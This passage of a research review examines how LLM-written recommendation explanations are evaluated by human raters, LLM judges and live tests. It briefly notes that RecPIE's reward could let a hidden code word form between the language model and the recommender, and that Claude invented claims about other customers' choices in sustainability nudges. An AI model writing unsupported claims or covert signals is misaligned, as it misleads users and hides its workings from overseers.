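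Some of the disagreement among participants was probably noise or differences in how they used the scale. Participants were supposed to answer as a viewer with a given history, which should have reduced the effect of their own tastes. They also agreed slightly more about persuasiveness and recommendation quality than about whether the explanation would help them notice wrong recommendations. If taste were the main cause, one would expect the opposite, since whether a film appeals is more personal than whether an explanation helps reveal errors.

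### What the averages can support

An average can be fairly reliable even when individual raters are not, because random errors partly cancel. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, had people score how similar pairs of words were. The reliability of one person's scores was 0.574, but for the mean of 13 people it was 0.940. A formula from 1910 predicts this gain. If r is the reliability of a single rater, the reliability of the mean of k raters is:

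k × r / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

The formula is exact only for a measure related to alpha, so it gives a rough answer here. With 17 raters per explanation and the highest agreement in the film study, 0.111, the estimated reliability of the average rating is (17 × 0.111) / (1 + 16 × 0.111) = 0.68. With the lowest agreement, 0.043, it is 0.43. These averages are too unreliable to pick out the best of 20 explanations.

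The average for a whole condition is more dependable, because it combines 48 scores from each of about 43 people. If people's personal averages have a standard deviation of 0.7, the difference between two conditions has a standard error of about 0.15. The path condition's average is 0.38 below the next lowest, or 2.5 standard errors, while the top four are all within 0.14 of one another, which is less than one standard error. The data can therefore support the claim that people rated the path texts lower than the rest, but can't rank the other four. People rated the invented histories highest in this sample, but may not in a second one.

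Averaging also does not remove errors that raters share. If nearly everyone is impressed by detail, or nobody can tell that a history is invented, adding raters only makes the mistaken average more precise.

### Fourteen language models as judges

Human studies are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that rates texts in place of people. Wardatzky and colleagues had 14 models rate every explanation from all 18 prompts on the same six statements. They included small models that run on a personal computer, much larger models with public weights, and three commercial models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Grok 4.1 Fast.

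The judges also disagreed about scores, and some gave generally higher scores than others. Average alpha was 0.21 among the large open models, 0.05 among the commercial ones and 0.03 among the small ones. The judges agreed much more on order. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other, averaged 0.66 between pairs of models.

The researchers asked the model judges every question five times, allowing a little randomness in their answers. Three models gave identical answers more than 70% of the time, but eight did so less than half the time, and the least consistent did so 16% of the time. At least some of the disagreement between judges was therefore random variation.

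Grok came closest to the human ratings, with an alpha of 0.446 and a tau of 0.409. Its ratings matched people's ratings better than those matched one another. This is likely because the comparison used average human ratings, which cancelled much of the individual noise, and covered all five conditions, including the unpopular path texts. Larger models generally did better than smaller ones.

The model judges' top choice was the prompt with only a viewing history, which people ranked fourth. People and judges put seven of the ten possible pairs of conditions in the same order, which gives a tau of (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.4, and all three disagreements involve that prompt. The judges rated the real histories only 0.04 points higher than the invented ones, which they ranked second, so the ratings give little evidence that they recognized the invented histories as false. The invented histories were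 also among the texts the judges disagreed on most, possibly because only some judges noticed a mismatch with the three films they had read about.

The explanations also affected how the judges rated the films. For each recommendation, the information about the three watched films and the recommended film stayed the same, and only the explanation changed. DeepSeek V3.1's average rating of the recommendation still ranged from 1.33 to 3.11, depending on the prompt used to generate the explanation. Claude Haiku 4.5's average varied least, from 1.74 to 2.55. Wardatzky and colleagues suggest that this influence resembles human behavior. Taking the explanation into account can be sensible, because one that mentions the viewer's love of thrillers gives the judge more evidence about whether a thriller would suit them, but that evidence is false if the love of thrillers is invented.

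### How another framework reached 70% agreement

*ALERT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a framework for testing explanations of Amazon products, reports better results. Its best automatic judge agreed with expert annotators about 70% of the time. The judge compares two explanations on four criteria: sound reasoning, clear language, an engaging story and a neutral tone. It picks the better explanation on each criterion separately, then follows the majority of those choices. One version uses Claude 3 Sonnet, which writes out its reasons before choosing, and the other uses a smaller model that produces only scores.

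The 70% comes from the scoring version, which made the same choice as the experts 71.1% of the time when Li and colleagues left out ties and 54.0% when they included them. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so without ties the agreement beyond chance is only (0.711 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.42. Grok's alpha with people in the film study was 0.446. The two figures come from different measures and data, but they suggest that the judges performed at a similar level. The *ALERT* figure is also imprecise because it rests on at most 88 pairs, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

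Other features of the design made agreement easier. Choosing between two texts removes differences in how people use a scale. A single model wrote all the film explanations, but these texts came from five quite different methods, such as copying a customer review or pointing to a similar purchase, so in many pairs one text was probably clearly better. The experts also followed a detailed procedure with worked examples, though alpha among the three experts was still only 0.24. Nine crowd workers voting together did almost as well as the judge, at 69.1% without ties and 55.0% with them.

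Judges can agree on which explanation is better without noticing that an explanation is about the wrong person. Li and colleagues tested separately whether judges notice such errors, by pairing original explanations with versions they had deliberately spoiled. The table shows how often each judge picked the original. Guessing would give 50%.

| What was wrong with the other version | Majority of nine crowd workers | Claude judge | Scoring judge |
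|---|---|---|---|
| It was about a different product | 92.2% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| It was full of jargon | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% |
| It gave false product details | 34.5% | 30.9% | 87.0% |
| The writing model had no user profile | 19.6% | 41.8% | 43.1% |
| It was written for a different user | 7.3% | 62.7% | 56.4% |

All the raters noticed when an explanation was about the wrong product. But the crowd workers chose the original over an explanation written for another user only 7.3% of the time, and over one written without any profile 19.6% of the time. Li and colleagues think the workers were judging superficial features. If the workers could also call a tie, some of these failures may mean only that they saw no difference. The automatic judges did better, but they still chose the explanation written without a profile more than half the time. The two studies therefore agree that an explanation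 can do very well with both human and model raters without any true information about the person it addresses.

LLM judges may be more dependable when their task is narrower. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix uses them to screen explanations that link a recommended title to one the member has already watched. The judge receives details of both titles and decides whether the explanation meets each of three requirements, which Netflix keeps confidential. It doesn't estimate how much people will like the explanation. Specialists wrote the requirements, and Netflix tuned the judge on about 900 examples that trained raters had labelled, with a reason for every failure. The tuning penalised the judge for wrong verdicts and for rejecting an explanation on the wrong grounds.

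During a five-week trial, at least three raters checked each of about 300 explanations a week. The judge's agreement with the majority verdict had to be no more than two standard deviations below the individual raters' average, and it met this standard every week. The standard is forgiving because it loosens when the raters disagree. Kong and colleagues also report that explanations that passed every requirement but still read as confusing or oddly framed kept turning up in the weekly reviews.

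## Google Maps recommendations: a choice among five explanations

An engineer can score a reason by asking people to judge it, or by feeding it to a recommender and checking whether the predictions improve. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, used the second method with places on Google Maps. Their system, RecPIE, trains a language model to write reasons that make a recommender more accurate. They then had people compare its reasons with those of four other systems, and people chose RecPIE's 61.5% of the time.

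Nobody knows the true reason for most visits. Two people may go to the same café for different reasons, and a language model can suggest several believable ones for each. Because there are no correct reasons to train on, Wang and colleagues call an explanation useful if it improves predictions of what people will like. They distinguish this usefulness from plausibility and faithfulness.

### From two reasons to one predicted rating

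One customer in the data had visited ten places around Mountain View, California, including Tea Era, Alexander's Patisserie and the salad chain Sweetgreen. RecPIE had to predict how this customer would rate Red Rock Coffee, an independent café that hosts live events.

Meta's language model Llama 3.1 receives the list of past visits, the new place, and a string of numbers that the system learns from ratings to represent the customer. It then writes a reason for the visit and a reason against it, each in at most two sentences. The reason for visiting Red Rock was that the café's local character and community events suited the customer's taste for independent, atmospheric places. The reason against it was that someone used to the polished patisserie and the efficient Sweetgreen might find the café "too chaotic and noisy".

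A smaller language model turns each reason into numbers. The recommender, a separate neural network, combines these with numbers that represent the customer, the café and the sequence of past visits. It also learns how much weight to give each reason. For Red Rock, it gave the reason in favour a weight of 0.92 and the reason against a weight of 0.11. It predicted 4.83 stars, and the customer had given 5. ExpCTR, a rival system that also uses written reasons, predicted 4.09.

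The size of the error determines the language model's reward:

reward = 1 / (1 + |predicted rating − actual rating|)

With the error measured in stars, a prediction of 4.83 gets a reward of 1 / 1.17 = 0.85, while 4.09 would have got 0.52. Reinforcement learning then makes the language model more likely to write the kinds of text that got high rewards. The language model trains while the recommender stays fixed, then the recommender trains on the new reasons, and they alternate until both converge.

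Both reasons, and every word in them, receive the same reward. The formula also doesn't compare the prediction with one made without the reasons, so a visit that is easy to predict earns a high reward whatever the model writes. Over many visits, the reward should still favor reasons that improve predictions, but the formula doesn't check whether a reason is true or makes sense to a reader.

The customer's review praised Red Rock as a place to work and to meet people. Wang and colleagues extracted four points from the review, and RecPIE's reason in favour matched three of them, missing only the one about work. The match required little insight into this customer, because the café's description already mentioned its community atmosphere and called it a place to socialise.

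### How much the recommender gained

The data contained 7.5 million ratings by 47,377 people. RecPIE's prediction error was 3.3% lower on one measure and 3.6% lower on another than that of the best of 21 other systems on each measure. RecPIE scored a randomly chosen visit rated 4 or 5 stars above one rated lower 65.8% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the best other system on this measure and 50% for guessing.

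The gains were larger when information was scarce. For people absent from the training data, RecPIE's error was 6.3% lower than the best competing model's. When trained on a quarter of the ratings, RecPIE still outperformed every competing model trained on all of them.

Wang and colleagues also replaced the two reasons with other inputs to find out where the improvement came from.

| What the recommender received | Prediction error | Ranking measure |
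|---|---|---|
| Extra adjustable numbers, with no text | 0.3075 | 64.0% |
| Reasons from the language model before training | 0.3098 | 64.1% |
| Summaries of the person's likes and dislikes | 0.3008 | 65.4% |
| Trained reasons, in favour only | 0.3011 | 65.2% |
| Trained reasons, for and against | 0.2976 | 65.8% |

Reasons from the untrained model did no better than numbers with no text behind them. Fluent, believable reasons therefore gave the recommender almost no help until the model was trained.

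The summaries described a person's preferences without mentioning the place being considered, yet they achieved about two-thirds of the reduction in error between the first row and the last. So on Google Maps, much of the benefit did not depend on explaining why this person would like this place. This may be true only of the Google Maps data, because the summaries did much worse on hotels, restaurants and films.

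### Choosing a reason for someone else's visit

Wang and colleagues recruited 566 people in California through Prolific for the human study. All were fluent in English and had at least an undergraduate degree. Each participant worked through six scenarios. In each one, they read a list of ten places and imagined having visited and liked them. They then saw a new place and imagined that they had visited and liked it too.

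In three scenarios, participants chose the most informative of five explanations, shown in random order. The new places in these scenarios were In-N-Out Burger, the discount store Ross and the ice cream chain Baskin-Robbins. In the other three scenarios, participants wrote their own explanation in one or two sentences. One of these used Red Rock Coffee and the same ten earlier visits.

Participants chose among explanations from RecPIE and four other systems: PETER, an older system that generates explanations along with its predictions; Llama 3, given a simple request for a reason; "Explanation-only", RecPIE's language model without any feedback from the recommender; and TallRec, a language model trained to make recommendations. The table shows how often participants chose each system's explanation, along with two automatic scores that compare each system's texts with ones the participants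 wrote themselves. One score estimates similarity in meaning, and the other is the share of the participants' points that the system's text also made.

| System | Chosen as most informative | Similarity in meaning | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RecPIE | 61.5% | 0.538 | 39% |
| PETER | 16.6% | 0.489 | 37% |
| Llama 3 | 10.2% | 0.443 | 37% |
| Explanation-only | 9.1% | 0.518 | 38% |
| TallRec | 2.6% | 0.470 | 38% |

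Participants chose RecPIE's explanation between 58% and 64% of the time in all three scenarios, compared with the 20% expected by chance. RecPIE also came first on both automatic scores and on two other scores, for informativeness and fluency.

The automatic scores and people's choices put the same option first, but their other rankings mostly differ. Explanation-only came second on both automatic scores but fourth in people's choices. People chose Llama 3 four times as often as TallRec, although TallRec's texts were closer to what participants wrote. The choices and the participants' texts came from different scenarios, which may explain some of these differences.

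The size of RecPIE's lead also depends on the method. Participants chose only their favorite of five texts, so a text that everyone found slightly better than the rest would receive 100% of the choices, the same as if it were far better. Similar texts can also split the vote. Llama 3 and Explanation-only both used a Llama model that had received no feedback from the recommender, and together they received 19.3%, more than PETER. If one of them had been left out, RecPIE would still have been far ahead, but the order of the others might have changed.

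### What participants could not choose

All five options were explanations, so if people chose one more often than the 20% expected by chance, that shows they preferred some explanations to others, but not that any explanation was better than none.

Participants also saw only explanations that favoured the visit, although RecPIE writes a reason against each place too. They already knew that the imaginary customer had liked the place, so they had no bad recommendation to reject. Like the raters in the GPT-3 study, they were choosing the best justification for an outcome they had been told to accept.

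Wang and colleagues also gave every participant the same history of visits, rather than using each person's own, so that people could judge all five explanations against the same facts. This is common practice in consumer research. They acknowledge that the study therefore measures how plausible and relevant an explanation seems given a history, not whether it identifies the participants' own motives.

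The history contained only names. One explanation for In-N-Out Burger included the claim "you visited Hobee's for its beloved coffeecake", but the list didn't show what the customer had eaten there. A real customer who had gone to Hobee's for an omelette would have noticed the mistake, but a participant playing the customer could only judge whether the coffeecake sounded likely.

In the study by Zhang and colleagues, outside annotators were poor at predicting users' own ratings of explanations, and supplying a user profile may not fix this. When the researchers added information about the user to the instructions for their model judges, the judges' ratings came no closer to the users' own and sometimes moved further away. People may use such information better than those models did, but the Google Maps study had no ratings from real customers for comparison.

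### Many raters, fifteen texts

The study collected 3,220 valid responses, of which about 1,600 were choices, so the margin of error around 61.5% is only about 2.4 percentage points. That margin describes how other people would probably choose among the same fifteen texts, and doesn't measure how RecPIE would do with other customers and places.

For that question, the number of scenarios matters more than the number of raters. If RecPIE and PETER were equally good, each winning half of all possible scenarios, RecPIE would still win all three tested scenarios one time in eight, and adding participants would not change that. The wide and consistent margins make luck less likely than this calculation suggests, but the evidence is still only three RecPIE texts, all about well-known chains. Thirty scenarios with 50 raters each would have required about the same number of choices and given far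 more evidence about the system.

The three texts may also not have been typical. Wang and colleagues reproduce other RecPIE explanations in an appendix to show how the system adapts to each customer. One recommends Walmart partly because its name supposedly resembles that of America's Tire, a shop the customer had visited. Another describes Walmart as a fast-food restaurant. A third argues against McDonald's on the ground that the customer had never been there, which is true of any new place. These explanations might have impressed participants much less.

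The fifteen texts also differed in style. Some were plain, such as "In-N-Out is also a fast-food place that sells burgers", and others were stiff, such as one that called Baskin-Robbins "an establishment of the same service model" as McDonald's. They differed in length too. The longest text in each of the three scenarios had 51, 47 and 42 words respectively, while the other twelve had 19 to 39. These three also gave the most detail about the new place and what the customer might enjoy there. The appendix doesn't identify which system wrote each text, but if RecPIE wrote the three longest, as seems likely, participants may have preferred them for their length or detail.

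To test whether length mattered, Wang and colleagues had each system write new explanations of 30 to 40 words, then repeated the accuracy tests and the automatic comparison with participants' own texts. RecPIE still came first. Its similarity score fell only from 0.538 to 0.532, and Explanation-only scored 0.516. Length therefore seems to have had little effect on the automatic scores. The researchers did not ask people to choose again, so it is unknown whether RecPIE would still win 61.5% of their choices at equal length. In earlier experiments with film explanations, people tended to rate longer texts more highly.

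The small number of texts also makes the cause of the preference uncertain. Wang and colleagues take the gap between RecPIE's 61.5% and Explanation-only's 9.1% as evidence that training on prediction errors produced better explanations. That would be striking, since the reward never included anyone's opinion of the text. But with three texts from each system, the gap could also reflect differences in length, tone or detail between those particular texts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their tests of RecPIE's parts do not identify the source of the 61.5%.

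### Faithful to the model or to the customer?

RecPIE's reasons have an advantage over most of the explanations in earlier experiments because the recommender uses them. On average, the two reasons account for about 39% of the weight the recommender gives to its inputs. But a reason can influence a prediction without correctly describing how the recommender made that prediction, so Wang and colleagues ran two further tests.

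In the first, they removed a place from the customer's history and measured how much the predicted rating changed, while keeping the explanation fixed. For RecPIE, removing a place the explanation mentioned changed the prediction 1.71 times as much as removing one it didn't mention. The ratio was 1.49 for TallRec and 1.04 for PETER. This is reasonable evidence that RecPIE's explanations tend to name places that matter to the prediction, but it doesn't show that those places matter for the stated reason. Alexander's Patisserie might affect the prediction for Red Rock because both sell coffee, even if the explanation attributes the effect to its atmosphere.

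In the second test, they replaced one place in a customer's history with a place another customer had visited, then generated a new explanation. Larger changes in the explanation tended to accompany larger changes in the prediction, with a correlation of 0.80 for both RecPIE and TallRec. RecPIE's correlation comes partly from its design, because the new explanation goes into the recommender. A change in the text can therefore change the prediction even if the text describes the recommender's workings badly.

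The best evidence on whether the reasons match those of real customers comes from REASONER, a dataset in which people gave their own reasons for individual choices. RecPIE scored highest on all four automatic measures. Its explanations covered only about 30% of the points in people's stated reasons, slightly more than the 28% covered by the next best system.

Wang and colleagues offer two more pieces of evidence, both weaker. First, they picked four cases with an obvious reason, such as recommending a third Japanese restaurant to a customer of two others. RecPIE's explanations named a relevant restaurant or shop every time, but so did those of all four rivals. The second piece of evidence is the 61.5% again, which they cite because they think a faithful explanation should match people's intuitions. Those people were judging an imaginary customer, so the figure is evidence of plausibility,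 and Wang and colleagues accept that it does not establish customers' true motives.

### Why a useful input may not help a person

RecPIE's recommender represents In-N-Out Burger as a set of numbers learned from ratings, with no built-in information that it sells burgers. A sentence that links In-N-Out to another burger restaurant can therefore give the recommender new information, though a Californian, who already knows what In-N-Out sells, may learn nothing from it.

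They also use the text differently. The recommender's final calculation represents each reason as eight numbers, and the recommender learns from millions of ratings which patterns in those numbers go with high or low scores. If the language model tended to mention parking whenever a customer was likely to be disappointed, the recommender could learn to lower its prediction whenever parking came up, even for places with excellent parking. The word would work as a code between the two programs and mislead a reader who didn't know the code. Wang and colleagues do not report finding such a code, but the reward would not discourage one.

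Usefulness to the recommender can also conflict with other measures of a good explanation. Wang and colleagues tried a different reward, based on whether a language model judged an explanation consistent with the customer's behavior. Training on that reward alone reduced the ranking measure from 65.8% to 64.2%.

Research on step-by-step reasoning has also examined whether the reasoning that helps a model is clear to people. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) tested the hypothesis that reasoning which makes models more accurate is no easier for people to interpret. Participants rated how well they understood raw reasoning from the model DeepSeek R1 at 3.46 out of 5, compared with 4.56 for correct reasoning generated by an algorithm. In a related study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025), people also found R1's reasoning more mentally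 demanding. These clarity ratings don't show which kind of reasoning would help people reach better answers.

More accurate predictions can still benefit people indirectly, even if the service never shows anyone a reason, because a better recommender suggests places they are more likely to enjoy.

RecPIE's reason against a visit may be more useful than its reason in favour to a person deciding whether to go. Someone looking for a quiet place to read would want to know that Red Rock Coffee might be noisy. The recommender gave that warning little weight because this customer was likely to enjoy the café, and the human study did not include such warnings.

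## Whether a reason changes the rating or choice it accompanies

Participants in the Google Maps study judged the reasons without judging the visits themselves. On a real service, a reason appears beside an item the reader has not yet accepted, and it may change their opinion of the item or whether they choose it. The cleanest way to measure this effect is to vary the reason, keep the item the same, and record what people say or do.

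### Arguments for and against the same answer

In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) had people rate how likely answers to everyday questions were. They took 100 multiple-choice questions, half about social situations and half about general common sense, and kept the official correct answer to each and a randomly chosen wrong one. OpenAI's GPT-4o then wrote one argument for and one against each of the 200 answers. For the question of where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, the official answer was a bedroom. The argument for it was that a bedroom is private and quiet, and the argument against it was that people in many households share one.

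Five people rated each answer with the argument for it, five with the argument against it and five with both, which produced 3,000 ratings. The scale ran from 1, "impossible", to 5, "very likely". The researchers compared these with 1,000 ratings from an earlier study, in which the same answers appeared without arguments. The table shows the mean ratings.

| Questions and answers | No argument | For | Against | Both |
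|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social situations: correct | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social situations: wrong | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| Common sense: correct | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| Common sense: wrong | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against an answer lowered the average rating in all four groups, by more than a point for correct answers. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by nearly half a point but lowered those of correct answers. Palta and colleagues suggest that the ratings of correct answers fell because people expect others to say no more than they need to, so a listener who hears an obvious answer defended may suspect that it is less certain than it looked.

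The drop could also have occurred because the ratings without arguments came from an earlier study. Anything that made the later raters less careful would have pulled high ratings down and low ones up. Comparing the "for" and "against" columns is safer because both come from the same study. Average ratings of the same answers were between 0.63 and 1.12 points higher with an argument for them than with an argument against them. The arguments only described circumstances in which the answer would be likely or unlikely, without giving evidence about the particular case. Longer arguments did not move ratings noticeably more than shorter ones.

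The arguments also brought the ratings of right and wrong answers closer together. Without arguments, correct answers to the social questions scored 1.77 points above wrong ones. The gap was 1.03 points with arguments in favour, 0.87 with arguments against and 0.97 with both. It shrank on the common-sense questions too, from 1.94 points to between 1.05 and 1.46. These comparisons rely on the earlier ratings, so part of the shrinkage may have other causes. GPT-4o had also written arguments for both right and wrong answers, so the presence of an argument didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. A system that argues only for answers it has some grounds to recommend might narrow the gap less.

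The arguments also influenced seventeen language models that rated the same answers, so replacing human raters with an LLM judge does not remove this influence. Unlike people, the models raised their ratings of correct answers when they read an argument in favour, by 0.25 to 0.42 points on average, depending on the questions and the group of models. For wrong answers the increase was 0.82 to 1.03 points. Arguments against correct answers lowered the ratings by about 1.7 points with OpenAI's models and 1.1 to 1.2 with the others. Palta and colleagues think OpenAI's models may have reacted more strongly because one of them wrote the arguments.

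### A relevance rating also measures the reason

Suppose a film service asks viewers how well *A Quiet Place* suits them, and shows the two sentences about suspense above the question. Their answers depend on both the film and the sentences. If the service starts showing reasons on the same day it installs a new recommender, and the average rating rises from 3.6 to 4.0, its engineers may credit the recommender with a gain that came from the text.

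A reason can have a large effect on the rating it accompanies. In the restaurant experiment by Leng and colleagues, the best explanation raised ratings of the match by about one point out of seven. Engineers should therefore collect relevance ratings without showing a reason if they want to measure how good the recommender is. To measure the reason's effect, they should change only the reason and keep everything else the same.

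Even a suggestion without a reason can distort ratings in this way. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 people decided which themes applied to excerpts from community conversations, such as discussions of vaccination in New York. Some of them saw labels suggested by a language model. They adopted many of these labels, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. They felt more confident than people who worked alone, but they were no faster and failed simple comprehension checks about as often.

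Schroeder and colleagues then scored the language models against the majority labels. The models scored significantly higher when the people who made the labels had seen model suggestions. A recommender could likewise score higher if engineers tested it against relevance ratings from people who had just read its reasons.

### Praise and criticism of three films

People may not act on the opinions they give in ratings. Balog and Radlinski, whose earlier experiment compared reasons written for seven aims, studied choices with Petrov in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias* (2023). They first asked 129 people which of 400 films they had seen and whether they had liked them. Three standard recommenders together ranked the films each person had not seen. Participants then imagined that they were travelling alone and could choose one of three films for free. The three films came from the top,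 middle and bottom thirds of their personal ranking, one from each.

Each person made 12 such choices. In two, they saw only the titles, posters and synopses. In the rest, every film also had an explanation made from four short phrases, which crowd workers had taken from customer reviews. A neutral explanation contained two points in the film's favour and two against it, such as "suspenseful" and "predictable". In eight of the choices, one randomly selected film had a slanted explanation, with three or four points on the same side, and the other two films had neutral ones.

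The table shows how often people chose a film from each third of their ranking, depending on the wording of that film's explanation.

| Film's place in the person's ranking | Neutral | More positive | More negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top third | 40% | 49% | 37% |
| Middle third | 28% | 42% | 30% |
| Bottom third | 32% | 38% | 21% |

The margins of error are seven to nine percentage points, so most single comparisons with the neutral column are inconclusive. For films in the middle, negative wording slightly raised the share, the opposite of the overall pattern. Averaging over the three rows gives a much clearer result. People chose a film 43% of the time when its explanation leaned positive and 29% when it leaned negative. With about 500 choices for each kind of explanation, chance would rarely produce a difference that large.

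The format made a large difference. Half of the explanations were lists with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down icon beside each phrase. For the other half, Google's language model PaLM turned the phrases into fluent sentences. Positive wording beat negative wording by an average of about 20 percentage points in lists but only about 7 in sentences, and the 7-point difference could be due to chance. Balog and colleagues conclude that their findings hold for both formats because most of the changes went in the same direction, but the evidence is considerably weaker for prose, the usual form of model-written reasons. They suggest that differences are harder to notice in fluent text than in lists with icons.

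### A generic reason may be worse than none

The phrases in that experiment were the same for every reader. Feng and colleagues tested whether it matters if a reason refers to the reader. Their 759 participants marked which of ten popular films they had seen, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended films they had not seen. One group received recommendations without explanations, a second received generic explanations that described only the recommended film, and a third received contextualised explanations that compared it with films the participant had watched. Both kinds of explanation could be up to 100 words long.

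Participants gave 2,740 sets of ratings on seven-point scales. The researchers combined most of the questions into three groups and asked separately how willing people were to watch the film.

| What people rated | No explanation | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust and scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency and helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
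| Willingness to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

People were less willing to watch a film after a generic explanation than after none. The difference was statistically significant in a test that treated all the ratings as independent, but many participants rated several films. When Feng and colleagues fitted a model that allowed for each person's general tendency to rate high or low, the estimated effect of a generic explanation on willingness was −0.23 (standard error 0.13). This narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, so generic explanations may reduce willingness, but these results don't establish that they do.

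Contextualised explanations still raised willingness by 0.28 compared with no explanation, and raised the combined score for transparency, trust and scrutability by 0.42. Their small advantages over no explanation on the other two groups of questions were no longer significant. The strongest result on willingness is the difference between the two kinds of explanation, which is about half a point in the model.

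The examples suggest that a jokey tone was one reason the generic texts did badly. In these texts, GPT-4 Turbo described *Interstellar* as "like a space burrito packed with sci-fi goodness" and wrote that the virtual world of *Ready Player One* had more layers than a grandmother's lasagna. The contextualised text for *Interstellar* was less jokey and compared the film with *Inception*, *Gladiator* and *Mad Max: Fury Road*. Participants were 53 years old on average, and one 68-year-old woman said in an interview that some descriptions were "a little over the top". The researchers changed only the request to link the film to the viewing history, but the tone seems to have changed too.

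Interviews with 30 participants also showed that it is hard to judge a reason separately from its film. The researchers had asked people to evaluate the explanations, but many judged the film too. One man said that if a film seemed to be for children, "it was a no for me". Others liked that the explanations linked the recommended film to films they knew. A 20-year-old woman said this link most influenced her decision whether to watch.

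That link was based on little information about participants' tastes. They had marked films as seen without saying whether they liked them, so an explanation could compare a film to *Gladiator* for someone who had hated *Gladiator*. Feng and colleagues warn that language models tend to treat a viewing history as a list of preferences, and that people may lose trust in a system that credits them with tastes they don't have. Their experiment lasted a single session, which was too short to show a loss of trust, and it recorded only what people said they were willing to watch.

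### Selling sustainable coffee and hotels

Better ratings do not necessarily lead to different choices. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) reports two experiments that measured both, one on instant coffee with 262 participants and one on hotels in Vienna with 267. Participants first stated what they wanted, such as a dark roast or a hotel with a pool, and ranked these wishes by importance. The system then offered four options that met the same top wishes. Two of them also had a sustainability attribute, either environmentally friendlier packaging for the coffee or an environmental certificate for the hotels.

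All four products came with a two-sentence explanation by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each participant saw one of four versions:

- **Preferences only:** the explanations said how the products met the person's wishes and didn't mention sustainability.
- **Plain disclosure:** for the two sustainable products, one sentence also named the attribute, for example that the coffee "uses post-consumer recycled packaging".
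- **Benefit:** that sentence described the good the attribute does, such as reducing landfill waste.
- **Social norm:** that sentence said that other customers had chosen the product because of the attribute.

The researchers removed prices, ratings and real brand names, and assigned pictures at random. Since half of the products were sustainable, people who ignored sustainability would choose a sustainable one about half the time. The table combines the two experiments and shows changes in ratings, on seven-point scales, relative to the first version.

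| Version | Chose a sustainable product | Explanations helped me choose | Difficulty of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences only | 51% | 5.34 | 3.60 |
| Plain disclosure | 54% | +0.47 | −0.21 (not significant) |
| Benefit | 69% | +0.50 | −0.84 |
| Social norm | 67% | +0.40 | −0.40 |

Plain disclosure raised the explanations' helpfulness ratings about as much as the other two versions did, but only those two had a detectable effect on what people chose. A study that collected only ratings would have found the three versions about equally useful. With about 130 people in each group, the experiments could have missed a modest effect of disclosure on choices. The results for coffee and hotels did not differ significantly.

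Halimeh and colleagues infer that wording matters more than information. The comparison among the last three versions fits this inference, since the sustainable products had the same attributes and visual badge in all three. But the first version had no badge, so comparisons with it test the text and badge together. The researchers added the badge because text alone had much weaker effects in a pilot, so the wording may need a badge to work as well as it did here.

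The social-norm sentences had a more serious problem. Claude was told to give "a concrete behavioral observation" about what similar customers had done, but it received only the person's preferences and the product's attributes, with no purchase data. One resulting text said that people browsing similar coffees had "widely chosen this product for its recyclable packaging", although the coffee had a fictional brand name. The researchers checked the texts for accuracy and judged that the product's attributes supported 99.2% of the sustainability claims, but this check covered the packaging and certificates, not what other customers had done. The unsupported sentences about other customers apparently influenced choices almost as much as descriptions of the environmental benefit did.

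Participants made choices rather than only giving opinions, but nobody paid for coffee or booked a room. The options had no prices, so choosing the greener product cost participants nothing. Halimeh and colleagues acknowledge that the effects may differ in real purchases, and note that nudges often have smaller effects in large field trials than in academic studies.

### Eight weeks of clicks at SK Telecom

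The South Korean company SK Telecom observed how customers of its live service responded to a recommender by Park and colleagues for eight weeks in July and August 2025. The recommender writes its reason before it names the item.

To train it, the researchers started with customers' past purchases and the item each bought next. They had a large language model, such as GPT-4o, explain why that item made sense, and discarded cases where it found no coherent explanation. They then trained a small version of Google's Gemma 3 to infer a customer's preferences from past purchases, then write a reason, and then recommend an item.

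In tests on Amazon purchases, the model ranked the correct item first for 6.83% of grocery customers, compared with 6.57% for the best rival. For office products, the figures were 5.14% and 3.15%. The model also did better when it wrote a reason before choosing than when it chose directly. Writing the reasons therefore seems to have improved the recommendations themselves.

In the live test, customers saw the model's top recommendation with its reason. They clicked on it 1.48 times as often as on recommendations that SK Telecom's staff selected, and 1.61 times as often as on those from a conventional machine-learning system. The staff and machine-learning recommendations came without reasons.

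Customers who saw reasons therefore also saw different items, and the tests on Amazon data suggest that those items were better chosen. If customers clicked on 2.00% of the conventional system's recommendations, they would have clicked on 3.22% of the new system's. To separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the items, the company would need to know how often customers would have clicked on the new items without the reasons.

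| Click rate for the new items without reasons (invented) | What the visible reasons would have done |
|---|---|
| 2.00% | Produced the whole increase |
| 2.80% | Produced about a third of it |
| 3.22% | Had no effect |
| 3.50% | Reduced clicks |

All four cases are consistent with the published ratio. A third group of customers would have shown which one was true. For this group, the model would still write a reason and use it to choose the item, but the service would hide the text. Comparing this group with customers who saw the text would show the effect of reading the reason, and comparing it with customers who used the conventional system would show the effect of the better choice of items.

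Even then, the extra text might increase clicks just by making the recommendation more noticeable. A group that saw a placebo, such as a sentence saying the item was popular, would help test for this. Park and colleagues give only the ratios, without the click rates or the number of customers, so readers cannot judge how precise the ratios are.

### A cleaner test at Netflix

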